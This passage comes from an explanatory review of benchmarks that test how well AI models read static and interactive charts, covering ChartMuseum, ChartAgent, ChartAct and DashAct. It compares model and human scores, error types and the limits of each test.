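The human scores come from one graduate student, who answered 50 questions of each type. The student's overall score of 85.02% is a simple average of the scores on the five types, while the model's overall score weights each type by its number of questions. Weighting the student's scores the same way gives about 84%, so the comparison hardly changes.

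Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90.5% on ChartQA to 55.81% on ChartQAPro. The wording and demands of the questions probably explain the drop better than visual clutter does. Claude scored 54.63% on ordinary charts, 57.42% on dashboards and 59.30% on infographics, and GPT-4o also did worst on ordinary charts. Claude scored only 43.58% when it answered directly, about 12 points lower than when it wrote out its steps.

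Among 150 errors that the researchers examined, the main problem for commercial models was still misreading values, especially on crowded charts or charts without printed numbers. Open models also struggled to follow instructions and to carry out several calculations in a row.

About a quarter of the questions also require skills that have little to do with seeing: keeping track of a conversation, imagining a change in the data, or noticing that a question has no answer. Claude scored 47.98% on unanswerable questions and 57.63% on the rest. It scored 65.29% on the questions that come with a paragraph of text, some of which can be answered from the paragraph alone, and 54.33% on those without one.

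Masry and colleagues conclude that open models had only seemed to catch up on ChartQA, because the best of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored just 37.17% on ChartQAPro. Comparing that with the 89.5% on ChartQA is not quite fair, since the higher score came from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. No model built for charts scored above 14% on ChartQAPro, which is stronger evidence that good results on older benchmarks may not carry over to new charts and questions.

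### How ChartMuseum separates text from sight

ChartMuseum (2025) distinguishes seeing from reading more directly. Thirteen computer scientists wrote its 1,162 questions without help from language models, using 928 images from 184 websites. The questions fall into four types based on how a person would most naturally find the answer.

Tang and colleagues count reading printed text as textual, even though it requires looking at an image. Finding the value of a pie slice labeled "37%" is textual, and so is any logic or arithmetic done once the values are in words. Judging that one bar is taller than another or estimating a bar's value from the axis is visual. In the wheat chart without printed numbers, "Which other bar is closest in height to Norland's bar for 2019?" would be a visual question. With the numbers printed on the bars, "What was Norland's average harvest?" would be a textual one.

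Some questions can be answered either by calculation or by looking at the chart. One asks which American city spends the largest share of income on rent, using a chart that overlays each city's rent bar on its income bar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided rent by income for each city and answered "New York". A person can see that New York's rent bar covers almost all of its income bar.

Synthesis questions need both methods. One requires working out how much plastic was recycled and then burned, using a diagram in which bands of different widths show where 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic ended up. People recycled 6% of the total. Recycled plastic that went back into use made up 1% of the total, and recycled plastic that was thrown away made up 4%, which a reader finds by subtracting the 55% discarded after a single use from the 59% discarded altogether. The remaining 1%, or 0.083 billion tonnes, was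 burned. OpenAI's o3 counted all the recycled plastic that didn't go back into use, 5% of the total, as burned, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the diagram didn't give the answer.

The researchers chose the types and settled them in discussion with a reviewer, so the boundaries depend on judgment. In one "textual" example, the task is to find which meat gives the most grams for $5, using a scatter plot of price against calories. The calculation is arithmetic, but the models began by estimating the position of each point, which would count as visual under the researchers' own definition.

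### Taking away the image

Tang and colleagues tested the distinction by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down all of a chart's printed text and its colours before seeing the question. They did not allow it to estimate any values. The model then answered from these notes alone.

| Benchmark | Notes only (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.1 | 87.4 |
| ChartMuseum | 15.2 | 61.3 |

On ChartQA, the model scored about 85% as high with the notes alone as it did with the image. Answering from the notes takes more than guessing without the chart, because the notes usually contain the numbers. The result shows that most ChartQA questions require reading printed text and reasoning about it, but not comparing or measuring marks. On ChartMuseum, the notes lacked most of what the model needed.

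The same pattern appears within ChartMuseum. These are the results on its 1,000 test questions, as percentages:

| Model | Visual | Synthesis | Either | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 510 | 133 | 234 | 123 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 78.9 | 48.4 |
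| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |

All four models did much worse on visual questions than on textual ones, with gaps ranging from 34.5 points for Gemini to 41.8 for GPT-4.1. Tang and colleagues describe the gap as 35% to 55%, but the lower figure is a difference in points, while the upper one is a model's loss as a percentage of its text score.

Unlike the models, people did better on visual questions than on the other types. In a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote was correct on 56 of the 57 visual questions (98%) and 37 of the 43 others (86%), or 93 overall.

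The two sets of questions still differ in more than the skill they test, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment using invented plots without text. One question asked which of several histograms had a long left tail. As the number of histograms grew from four to nine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily while people's barely changed. Adding histograms tests search as well as perception, because there are more shapes to check, but each shape is easy for a person to judge.

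In a sample of 50 errors each from Claude and Gemini, Claude's most common mistake (34% of its errors) was picking out the wrong element, for example by matching a colour to the wrong legend entry. Gemini made this mistake in 28% of its errors and misread positions along an axis equally often. Claude also chose an unsuitable method in 16% of its errors, usually by estimating exact values when the question only needed a comparison. Arithmetic slips and misunderstood questions accounted for 6% of Claude's errors and 2% of Gemini's.

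### Several charts in one question

Published figures often put several charts side by side. *Do you "see" what I "see"?* gives estimates that such figures make up 30% to 60% of scientific charts, and CharXiv contains 1,427 of them. A reader must first find the right chart and sometimes use a value from one chart to read another.

*Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) tested how much worse models do when they have to find the right chart among several. It took 365 questions from an earlier benchmark, each answerable from a single chart, and showed models either that chart alone or one image that merged it with other charts. Since the questions were the same, the difference in scores should show how much the extra charts hurt. The three commercial models scored 27 to 37 points lower on the merged images.

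Most of that loss probably comes from search, but the experiment may exaggerate it. The researchers replaced phrases such as "the first chart" with "the chart", so some questions may fit more than one chart in the merged image. Merging can also leave fewer pixels for each chart, which makes small marks harder to see.

Their own benchmark, PolyChartQA, has 534 figures from computer science papers. (A multilingual benchmark from 2025 has the same name.) People wrote 519 of its questions and GPT-4.1 generated another 2,175, which the researchers checked. These are the scores of the commercial models:

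| Model | Questions by people (%) | Questions by GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.70 | 74.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.02 | 80.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.96 | 85.98 |

GPT-4.1 came last of the three models on the questions people wrote and first on the questions it generated. It scored 27 points higher on the generated questions, while the other two scored only 9 and 12 points higher. The generated questions were easier for all three, but a model's own questions may also suit its strengths, which makes them a poor basis for comparing it with other models.

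Efat and colleagues also examined a third of the human-written questions that every model got wrong. Models chose the wrong line in 21% to 26% of cases, misread a value in 15% to 26% and used the wrong chart in 15% to 21%. The first two are mainly visual errors, although choosing a line also involves using the legend, and the third is a search error.

*LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) emphasizes arithmetic more. It uses sets of related charts generated from shared data, so that, for example, a chart of a price index agrees with a chart of inflation. Each set of charts has an average of 6.5 images, 31.2 questions and about 717 data points.

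The program that builds a set records how every quantity was calculated, so it can present the same information in two ways. The extended version gives the model all the charts, including ones that plot intermediate results, while the in-depth version gives it only the smallest group of charts with enough information to answer the question. For the wheat data, the extended version might include a chart of the yearly gap between the two countries. The in-depth version would show only the harvests, so the model would have to do the subtraction.

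Nine of the ten models scored higher on the extended version, although it gave them more images to search, so the extra arithmetic required by the minimum set of charts hurt them more than the extra charts did. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the best of them, scored 85.76% with all the charts and 81.22% with the minimum. People scored 83.10% with all the charts and a calculator. The smaller Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 83.32% with all the charts to 69.20% with the minimum.

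Accuracy also fell as the number of calculation steps rose. On questions with five steps, the models averaged 53.7% in the extended version and 33.8% in the in-depth one. Some decline is unavoidable because a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. Questions with this many steps are rare in LongChart, where the average is about 1.4.

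Xiao and colleagues also asked models to draw a box around the marks that supported an answer. The best model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 57.6%, and many boxes were in the wrong place or surrounded a whole plot. Producing coordinates may itself interfere with answering, so the drop doesn't prove that models reached their earlier correct answers without using the right marks.

*Do you "see" what I "see"?*, from October 2026, separates search from arithmetic in a different way. Its program drew 200 figures, about 41% of them with several panels, and asked about either the whole figure or one panel. No question combines values from two panels. The models were mostly small, cheap versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a histogram had many bars, they tended to undercount them. They also misread labels on the vertical axis more often than on the horizontal one, probably because the text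 is turned sideways. The paper has no human baseline, so it is unclear how hard the figures are for people.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models have closed most of the gap on ChartMuseum. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, an online review, lists scores for three Anthropic models with and without Python tools, which let a model run code while it works on a question:

| Model | ChartQAPro, no tools (%) | ChartQAPro, tools (%) | ChartMuseum, no tools (%) | ChartMuseum, tools (%) |
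|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 | not listed | not listed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 71.2 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 92.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 85.9 | 93.2 |

The review labels each pair of scores "with/without tools", but the reverse order fits better. The review also says that Mythos 5 was often well ahead of Mythos Preview without tools and about level with tools, which matches the ChartMuseum scores only if the first figure in each pair is the one without tools. The models date from June 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 by September, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

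The best ChartMuseum score rose from 63.0% in May 2025 to 85.9% without tools about a year later. With tools, Mythos 5 reached 93.2%, about the same as the human score of 93.0%. The human score comes from only 100 questions, and individual participants' scores ranged from 76% to 96%, so the benchmark can no longer show clearly whether the best models do worse than people.

ChartQAPro scores have risen much less. Without tools, the three models score within about two points of one another, and all are at least 12 points below the human score of about 84%. Some of the failures may come from disputable reference answers or strict rules on answer format.

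In 2026, the nine commercial models that had nearly mastered ChartQA averaged only 59.2% on a sample of CharXiv questions.

Longer reasoning has not reliably fixed visual errors. In 2025, extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ChartMuseum score only from 60.3% to 61.7%. Kelly and colleagues at Google similarly reported that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a general test of 544 questions that are easy for people.

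The 18 models made 58,752 attempts and got 5,552 wrong. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which is about 7% of all attempts. Visual perception remained the main weakness on this set of questions. But this share isn't an error rate for charts, because it depends on how many of the questions include images, and because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

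## What a fixed image leaves out

People reading a chart may enlarge a crowded corner, lay a ruler against two bars or, on a web page, hover over a bar to see its exact value. The benchmarks described so far leave this out because they give the model a finished picture, assuming that one look at one resolution is enough and that everything the answer needs is already visible. Researchers have let models examine still images more closely by cropping, measuring and running code on them. To include information that isn't visible at first, researchers have had to replace the image with a live chart.

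### Looking again at the same picture

Many models shrink large images before processing them. If the wheat chart is one panel of a large screenshot and the model halves the screenshot's width and height, a million tonnes takes up 2.5 pixels instead of five. Cropping the panel from the original and processing it at full size restores the five pixels. Enlarging a picture that was small to begin with adds no detail.

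According to *Hierarchical Visual Agent* (2026), newer models that accept higher resolutions need cropping tools less often, but still need them sometimes. Cropping can also make useful information harder to find in a long session, because each crop usually joins a growing record that the model rereads at every step.

A model can also use a program to find the edge of a bar in the pixels and convert its position into a value. PlotQA's pipeline did this in a fixed order for every chart. In newer systems, a vision-language model chooses which program to run next and examines the output.

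### One question through ChartAgent

*ChartAgent* describes a system of this kind built around GPT-4o. GPT-4o chooses a small task, calls a tool to carry it out, inspects the result and decides what to do next. It can go through up to 15 rounds, but a question takes five to seven calls to the model on average.

For the question "How much more wheat did Norland harvest than Sudova in 2020?", the tools would work as follows:

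1. GPT-4o describes the chart as a grouped bar chart with a legend and no printed values. If the bars had numbers on them, the system would send the question straight to GPT-4o. Without them, it starts the loop and adds one or two worked examples for bar charts to the prompt.
2. One tool crops the legend and numbers its entries. Another returns the colour of Sudova's patch, orange.
3. A cleaning tool erases the title and legend so that they cannot interfere with later steps.
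4. The bar-finding tool uses Segment Anything, a program that outlines the regions of an image. It keeps the orange regions, finds "2020" on the axis with OCR and returns the orange bar closest to that label.
5. The axis tool pairs the printed numbers with their heights in pixels, such as 20 with 100 and 30 with 150. Sudova's bar ends at 125, so interpolation gives 25.
6. The same steps give 30 for Norland, and an arithmetic tool subtracts 25 from 30.

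Most of the visual tools also return a picture with their result drawn on it, such as an outline around the chosen bar. If the outline is around the wrong bar, GPT-4o can change the settings or try another tool. If nothing works, it answers directly from the chart. In a sample of 30 runs, GPT-4o found fault with a tool's output in half, and it recovered in about 70% of those.

On ChartBench's charts without printed values, ChartAgent scored 60.81%, compared with 43.50% for Qwen2-VL, the best of the other models, and 36.15% for GPT-4o alone. On charts with printed values, ChartAgent and GPT-4o both scored 94.33%, because ChartAgent passes those questions to GPT-4o. On ChartX, which has more varied charts and questions, ChartAgent scored 44.16% on charts without printed values, less than five points above GPT-4o.

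The ChartBench average hides large differences between chart types. Each row below covers 100 questions about charts without printed values, and the scores are percentages:

| Chart type | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | ChartAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bars, one series | 59 | 97 | 76 |
| Horizontal bars, stacked | 10 | 17 | 82 |
| Horizontal box plots | 20 | 13 | 89 |
| Ring charts | 32 | 12 | 94 |
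| Lines, one series | 75 | 85 | 81 |
| 3D bars, stacked | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Radar charts, filled | 20 | 11 | 20 |

ChartAgent's tools helped most where reading a value takes more than measuring its distance from zero. Most segments of a stacked bar, for example, start partway along the axis, so the reader has to measure both ends and subtract. On plain bars, Qwen2-VL without tools outscored ChartAgent. On the 3D and radar charts, ChartAgent's scores are identical to GPT-4o's, presumably because it had no suitable tool and fell back on that model.

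The measurements are close but not exact. When answers had to be within 0.1% of the true value, ChartAgent scored 40.16% on the whole benchmark and GPT-4o scored 39.19%. With a 1% margin, ChartAgent scored 59.84% and GPT-4o scored 42.14%.

### What a score with tools measures

In ChartAgent, GPT-4o matches words to legend entries and checks outlines, while programs find the edges and calculate the values, much as a person with a ruler must still find the right bar but no longer has to judge its length by eye. ChartAgent's score of 60.81% therefore describes the whole system, and is not evidence that GPT-4o can judge lengths by eye better than its own score of 36.15% suggests.

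A model that can crop and enlarge a chart still has to judge lengths itself, so these tools fit more easily into a test of perception. In an experiment that gave GPT-4o the same loop with different tools, ChartAgent beat a version with no tools by 32.6 points and a version with general image tools, such as cropping and zooming, by 30.0. The general tools therefore added only 2.6 points overall, and one point on numerical questions about charts without printed values. GPT-4o had trouble turning a position into a number on these charts, and a closer look helped little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, gained about seven points on ChartMuseum when it could run Python.

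According to *ChartAgent*, most of the remaining errors came from the tools misreading the image, for example when a legend covered a bar or OCR failed on white text against yellow. A better OCR program would raise the score without any change to the vision-language model.

A final answer cannot show which part of such a system failed. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, train a model to write out the chart type, data table and calculation before it answers. They check the type and table against the correct ones and reward the calculation for resembling a reference solution. The table's reward is the share of correct column headings plus the share of correct cells, with a small bonus for valid formatting.

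Such a check would expose a model that confuses the two colours in the wheat chart but still gets the gap for 2020 right. Only the years in its table would be right, so six of the nine cells would have the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues use the check for training, but a benchmark could report the result beside the answer score. Their version requires cells to match exactly, which would be too strict for charts whose values a model has to estimate.

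### Charts that show more when the user acts

An interactive chart shows further information when the user hovers, clicks, zooms or filters, and cropping a fixed image of the chart cannot recover that information. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Interactive*, treat an interaction as a user's action together with the change it makes to the chart. They list eight actions: hovering, clicking, double-clicking, opening a context menu, zooming, dragging to select a region, dragging an element elsewhere and pressing a key. The chart may respond by highlighting some marks, removing others, adding a label or moving to another part of the data.

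An interactive version of the wheat chart might show "25.3" in a small box, called a tooltip, when the pointer rests on Sudova's bar for 2020. Clicking "Norland" in the legend might hide the blue bars, and a slider might add the years before 2019. A screenshot shows the chart in only one of these states.

### How ChartAct tests live charts

*ChartAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 673 interactive charts from the websites of eight charting libraries, including Plotly, Highcharts and Apache ECharts. It leaves out charts whose animations revealed no new data and charts that never settled into a stable state. It includes line, bar, pie and bubble charts, heatmaps, box plots and a mixed group.

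GPT-5 wrote six questions with answers for each chart, 4,038 in all. Reviewers then removed or rewrote questions that were unclear or wrong. They also rejected questions that a person could answer from the opening view, and questions whose answers were in the page's code but couldn't be found through normal use. This left 1,440 questions, about 36% of the drafts.

The model works in a Chrome window on a virtual computer. It receives a screenshot, writes one or more lines of Python to move or click the mouse, and receives a new screenshot a second later. It has 15 steps and may not inspect the page's source. Each question appears twice, once with the chart alone on a page and once with the chart inside a dashboard-style page. A program assembled the dashboard-style pages from templates written by GPT-5.4. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grades the final answer by a majority of three votes.

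These are the success rates of seven of the 11 models, as percentages:

| Model | Questions per setting | Clean page | Dashboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,440 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 300 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 58.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1,440 | 55.6 | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1,440 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 39.2 |
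| Gemma 4 31B | 1,440 | 31.3 | 14.9 | 23.1 |

Every model did worse in the dashboard. The drop is clearest for the models that answered all 1,440 questions in both settings, because the charts and questions were identical. Kimi K2.5 lost almost 19 points and Qwen3.6-Plus almost 31. Scores fell most on line charts, probably because the model has to place the pointer on one of many neighbouring data points, and a crowded page that needs scrolling makes this harder.

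### Why models failed on ChartAct

Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure but don't count how often each occurred. Some models answered from the opening screenshot without interacting with the chart. Others hovered, but over a bar or slice next to the correct one. In dashboards, models sometimes interacted with the wrong object, such as another chart or a box with a headline figure.

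In one pie chart, the oxygen slice is labeled 52.6%. Answering the question required the underlying value, 4,500, which appears only when the pointer is on the slice. Most models read the label correctly and answered 52.6%, but failed to detect that the picture did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 hovered over the slice and answered correctly.

On the clean page, a model hovered over the group labelled A0 in a bar chart and read its two values. In the dashboard, it hovered over A1 instead, so it read the wrong group's values and answered incorrectly.

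In a third example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded by scrolling to a box plot, hovering over one box after another and comparing their lowest values to find the smallest. This takes persistence and record-keeping as much as vision. The model's input keeps only the last seven rounds, so after ten hovers the first three readings are gone unless the model has repeated them in its notes.

Hovering also makes part of the task easier, because a model can put the pointer anywhere on a bar and read the number that appears instead of measuring the bar against the axis, as it must on a still chart without printed values. A high ChartAct score shows that a model can find marks and uncover their values, but it is weak evidence of how well the model judges lengths.

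### How far to trust the ChartAct scores

The charts come from websites that showcase charting libraries. These examples tend to be tidy and respond well to the mouse, while charts on news or company sites may not. Programmers also copy them widely along with their data, so some models may have been trained on the numbers. The dashboards are also artificial, because they surround a chart with distractions but the questions concern only that chart. Using a real dashboard often requires combining information from several charts.

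GPT-5's drafts probably reflect its own biases about which questions to ask. GPT-4.1 did unusually well on its own questions in PolyChartQA, so GPT-5.5 might have had a similar advantage here, although it finished only third. The grader's three votes offer limited protection against grading errors because they all come from the same model, with settings that make its output nearly repeatable. If it misjudges an answer once, it will probably do so again.

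The expensive models answered only 300 questions in each setting. Huang and colleagues chose these questions so that eight cheaper models would score almost the same on them as on the full set. The scores differed by about 0.1 points on average, but this check used the same eight models that had guided the selection, so it does not show that the sample is equally fair to Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

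The 300 clean-page questions and the 300 dashboard questions were chosen separately. Claude's drop of 1.7 points is a difference of five correct answers on partly different questions, so it may be noise. Gemini's drop from 61.0% to 31.0% is far too large to be noise. Settings could still explain part of Gemini's low average, because it ran with a low level of reasoning while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro ran with a high one. But Kimi K2.5 came second overall with extended reasoning switched off, so a high score did not require it.

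### Clicking or seeing

A model can understand a chart and still miss a small target with the mouse. Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of this in *DashboardQA*, before ChartAct. They wrote 405 questions, partly with language models, about 112 real dashboards from Tableau Public, a site where people publish interactive charts. Answering usually requires choosing from a menu, switching tabs or comparing several views. By their count, 21 of 294 tasks need a single view, while 228 need two or three.

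Some models were tested with screenshots alone and then with an added accessibility tree, a text list of the page's buttons, menus and labels. In another setup, GPT-4o decided what to click and Jedi, a small model trained to find things on a screen, located it.

| System | Screenshots (%) | Screenshots and text list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.50 | 22.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86 | 38.69 |
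| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 22.69 | 18.50 |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 33.09 | not tested |

Jedi nearly tripled GPT-4o's score, so much of GPT-4o's original failure probably came from missing its targets. The text list more than tripled Gemini's score. Like oracle OCR in DVQA, the list removes some of the work of reading and locating, but OpenAI's agent did slightly worse with it.

Even the best of these systems failed on most questions. In a sample of difficult cases, models failed to track which menu items they had already selected and repeated the same steps until they ran out of turns. One was wrong about the year it had used in an earlier step. Some screenshots were taken before the dashboard had updated and left the model with outdated information, an error that cannot occur with a still image.

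Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DashAct*, published in September, separate these causes more systematically. They recorded people answering 348 questions on 142 real dashboards and marked the essential steps, such as opening a filter or hovering over a bar. Models then faced three tasks:

- They answered the question on the live dashboard, with up to 20 turns.
- They received the screenshot and the correct history just before an essential step, and had to choose the next action and its position.
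- They received a description of the target, and only had to point to it.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Correct next action (%) | Hits on named controls (%) | Hits on named marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.7 | 47.9 | 90.3 | 64.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.7 | 49.8 | 94.4 | 53.4 |
| OpAgent-32B | 33.0 | 34.0 | 88.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

All nine models that took the full test were better at finding buttons and menus than marks. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for target size. A button usually has its name printed on it, but to find Sudova's bar for 2020 a model needs the legend and the axis. Difficulty locating marks is therefore a separate visual weakness, and it matters even when a tooltip will supply the number.

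GPT-5 answered only 14.1% of questions correctly, but it may have understood the dashboards better than that score implies. Given the correct history, it pointed to the right part of the dashboard 61.8% of the time but hit the target only 8.1% of the time. These results suggest that it had trouble turning what it saw into exact screen positions, a skill that questions about a still image do not require.

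Of the essential steps that Gemini, the strongest model, missed on the live dashboards, it got 26.8% right when given the correct history and screenshot, another 38.3% when told what to point to, and another 16.7% when Zhang and colleagues highlighted or isolated the relevant part of the screen. The remaining 18% or so are unexplained. Some of the successes may be luck, since each task was a fresh attempt, but the pattern suggests that Gemini struggled mostly with reaching the right state or deciding what to do there, and less with pointing.

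Cropping the screen to the relevant panel lowered Claude Sonnet 5's hit rate from 75.2% to 62.0%, while greying out everything else raised it to 80.1%. Cropping removes the surrounding layout and changes the target's size and position, whereas greying out removes the distractions but leaves the target where it was.

Better pointing also did little to improve the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to plan its actions and find its targets. On 35 test questions, the share of essential steps it completed rose from 14.0% to 51.2%, but its correct answers rose only from two (5.7%) to three (8.6%). Other models sometimes completed every essential step and still answered wrongly, especially when they had to combine values from several views.

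### Writing the interactive chart

Benchmarks can test interactive charts by asking a model to write the chart's code rather than use a mouse. *Beyond Static Charts* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind with 2,779 tasks. In 375 of them, the model receives a picture of a chart and a description of a state, such as a tooltip open on a certain bar, and must write a program that draws the chart and can reach that state.

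A script then switches the chart to the requested state without moving a pointer and takes a picture. GPT-4o compares this picture with the reference and scores the accuracy of the displayed data from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.690 when it only had to reproduce a static chart and 3.567 on the interactive tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 4.769 to 3.769. Bian and colleagues conclude that models can often draw a tooltip but attach the wrong data to it.

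Part of the drop may come from misreading the original chart. If a static copy of the wheat chart makes Sudova's bar one pixel too tall, nobody will notice, but the same error becomes visible once a tooltip shows the number.

The script can also open the wrong tooltip because it identifies a mark by its position in the program, for example the first item of the first series. If a model's program lists Sudova before Norland, the chart may look and behave correctly, but the script will open the tooltip for the wrong country. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable test needs names or other stable labels in such cases.

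*MV-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build dashboards with linked charts from images. The benchmark in *WidgetVA* (2026) leaves out datasets whose typical questions could be answered from a single static view, much as ChartAct's reviewers removed such questions.

### What each kind of test can ask

A fixed image gives every model the same evidence, so the result does not depend on how quickly a page loads, how many turns the model has or whether it can control a mouse. Researchers can redraw the chart with one feature changed and attribute a difference in scores to that feature. They can also ask thousands of questions, because each needs only one response. Because of ChartAct's cost, Huang and colleagues tested their strongest models on about a fifth of the questions.

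Fixed images are also easier to preserve. A ChartQA image from 2022 is the same today, but the owner of a Tableau Public dashboard can edit or remove it, which would change the test for later models. ChartAct reduces this risk by running its charts in a controlled environment.

A benchmark that uses fixed images cannot test whether a model will look for missing information. If the wheat chart's tooltip gives Sudova's harvest as 25.3, such a benchmark can either accept 25 as close enough or count the question as unanswerable. CharXiv and ChartQAPro include questions whose correct answer is that the chart does not give the information. These questions test whether a model notices that information is missing, but not whether it knows how to find it.

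Live charts can show that a model chose sensible actions, but a wrong answer may come from mistakes in planning, pointing, memory, reading or arithmetic. DashAct separates planning from pointing by giving models the correct screenshot before each essential step. It does not include a similar test for reading and arithmetic, which would give a model all the screenshots a person needed and ask only for the answer.
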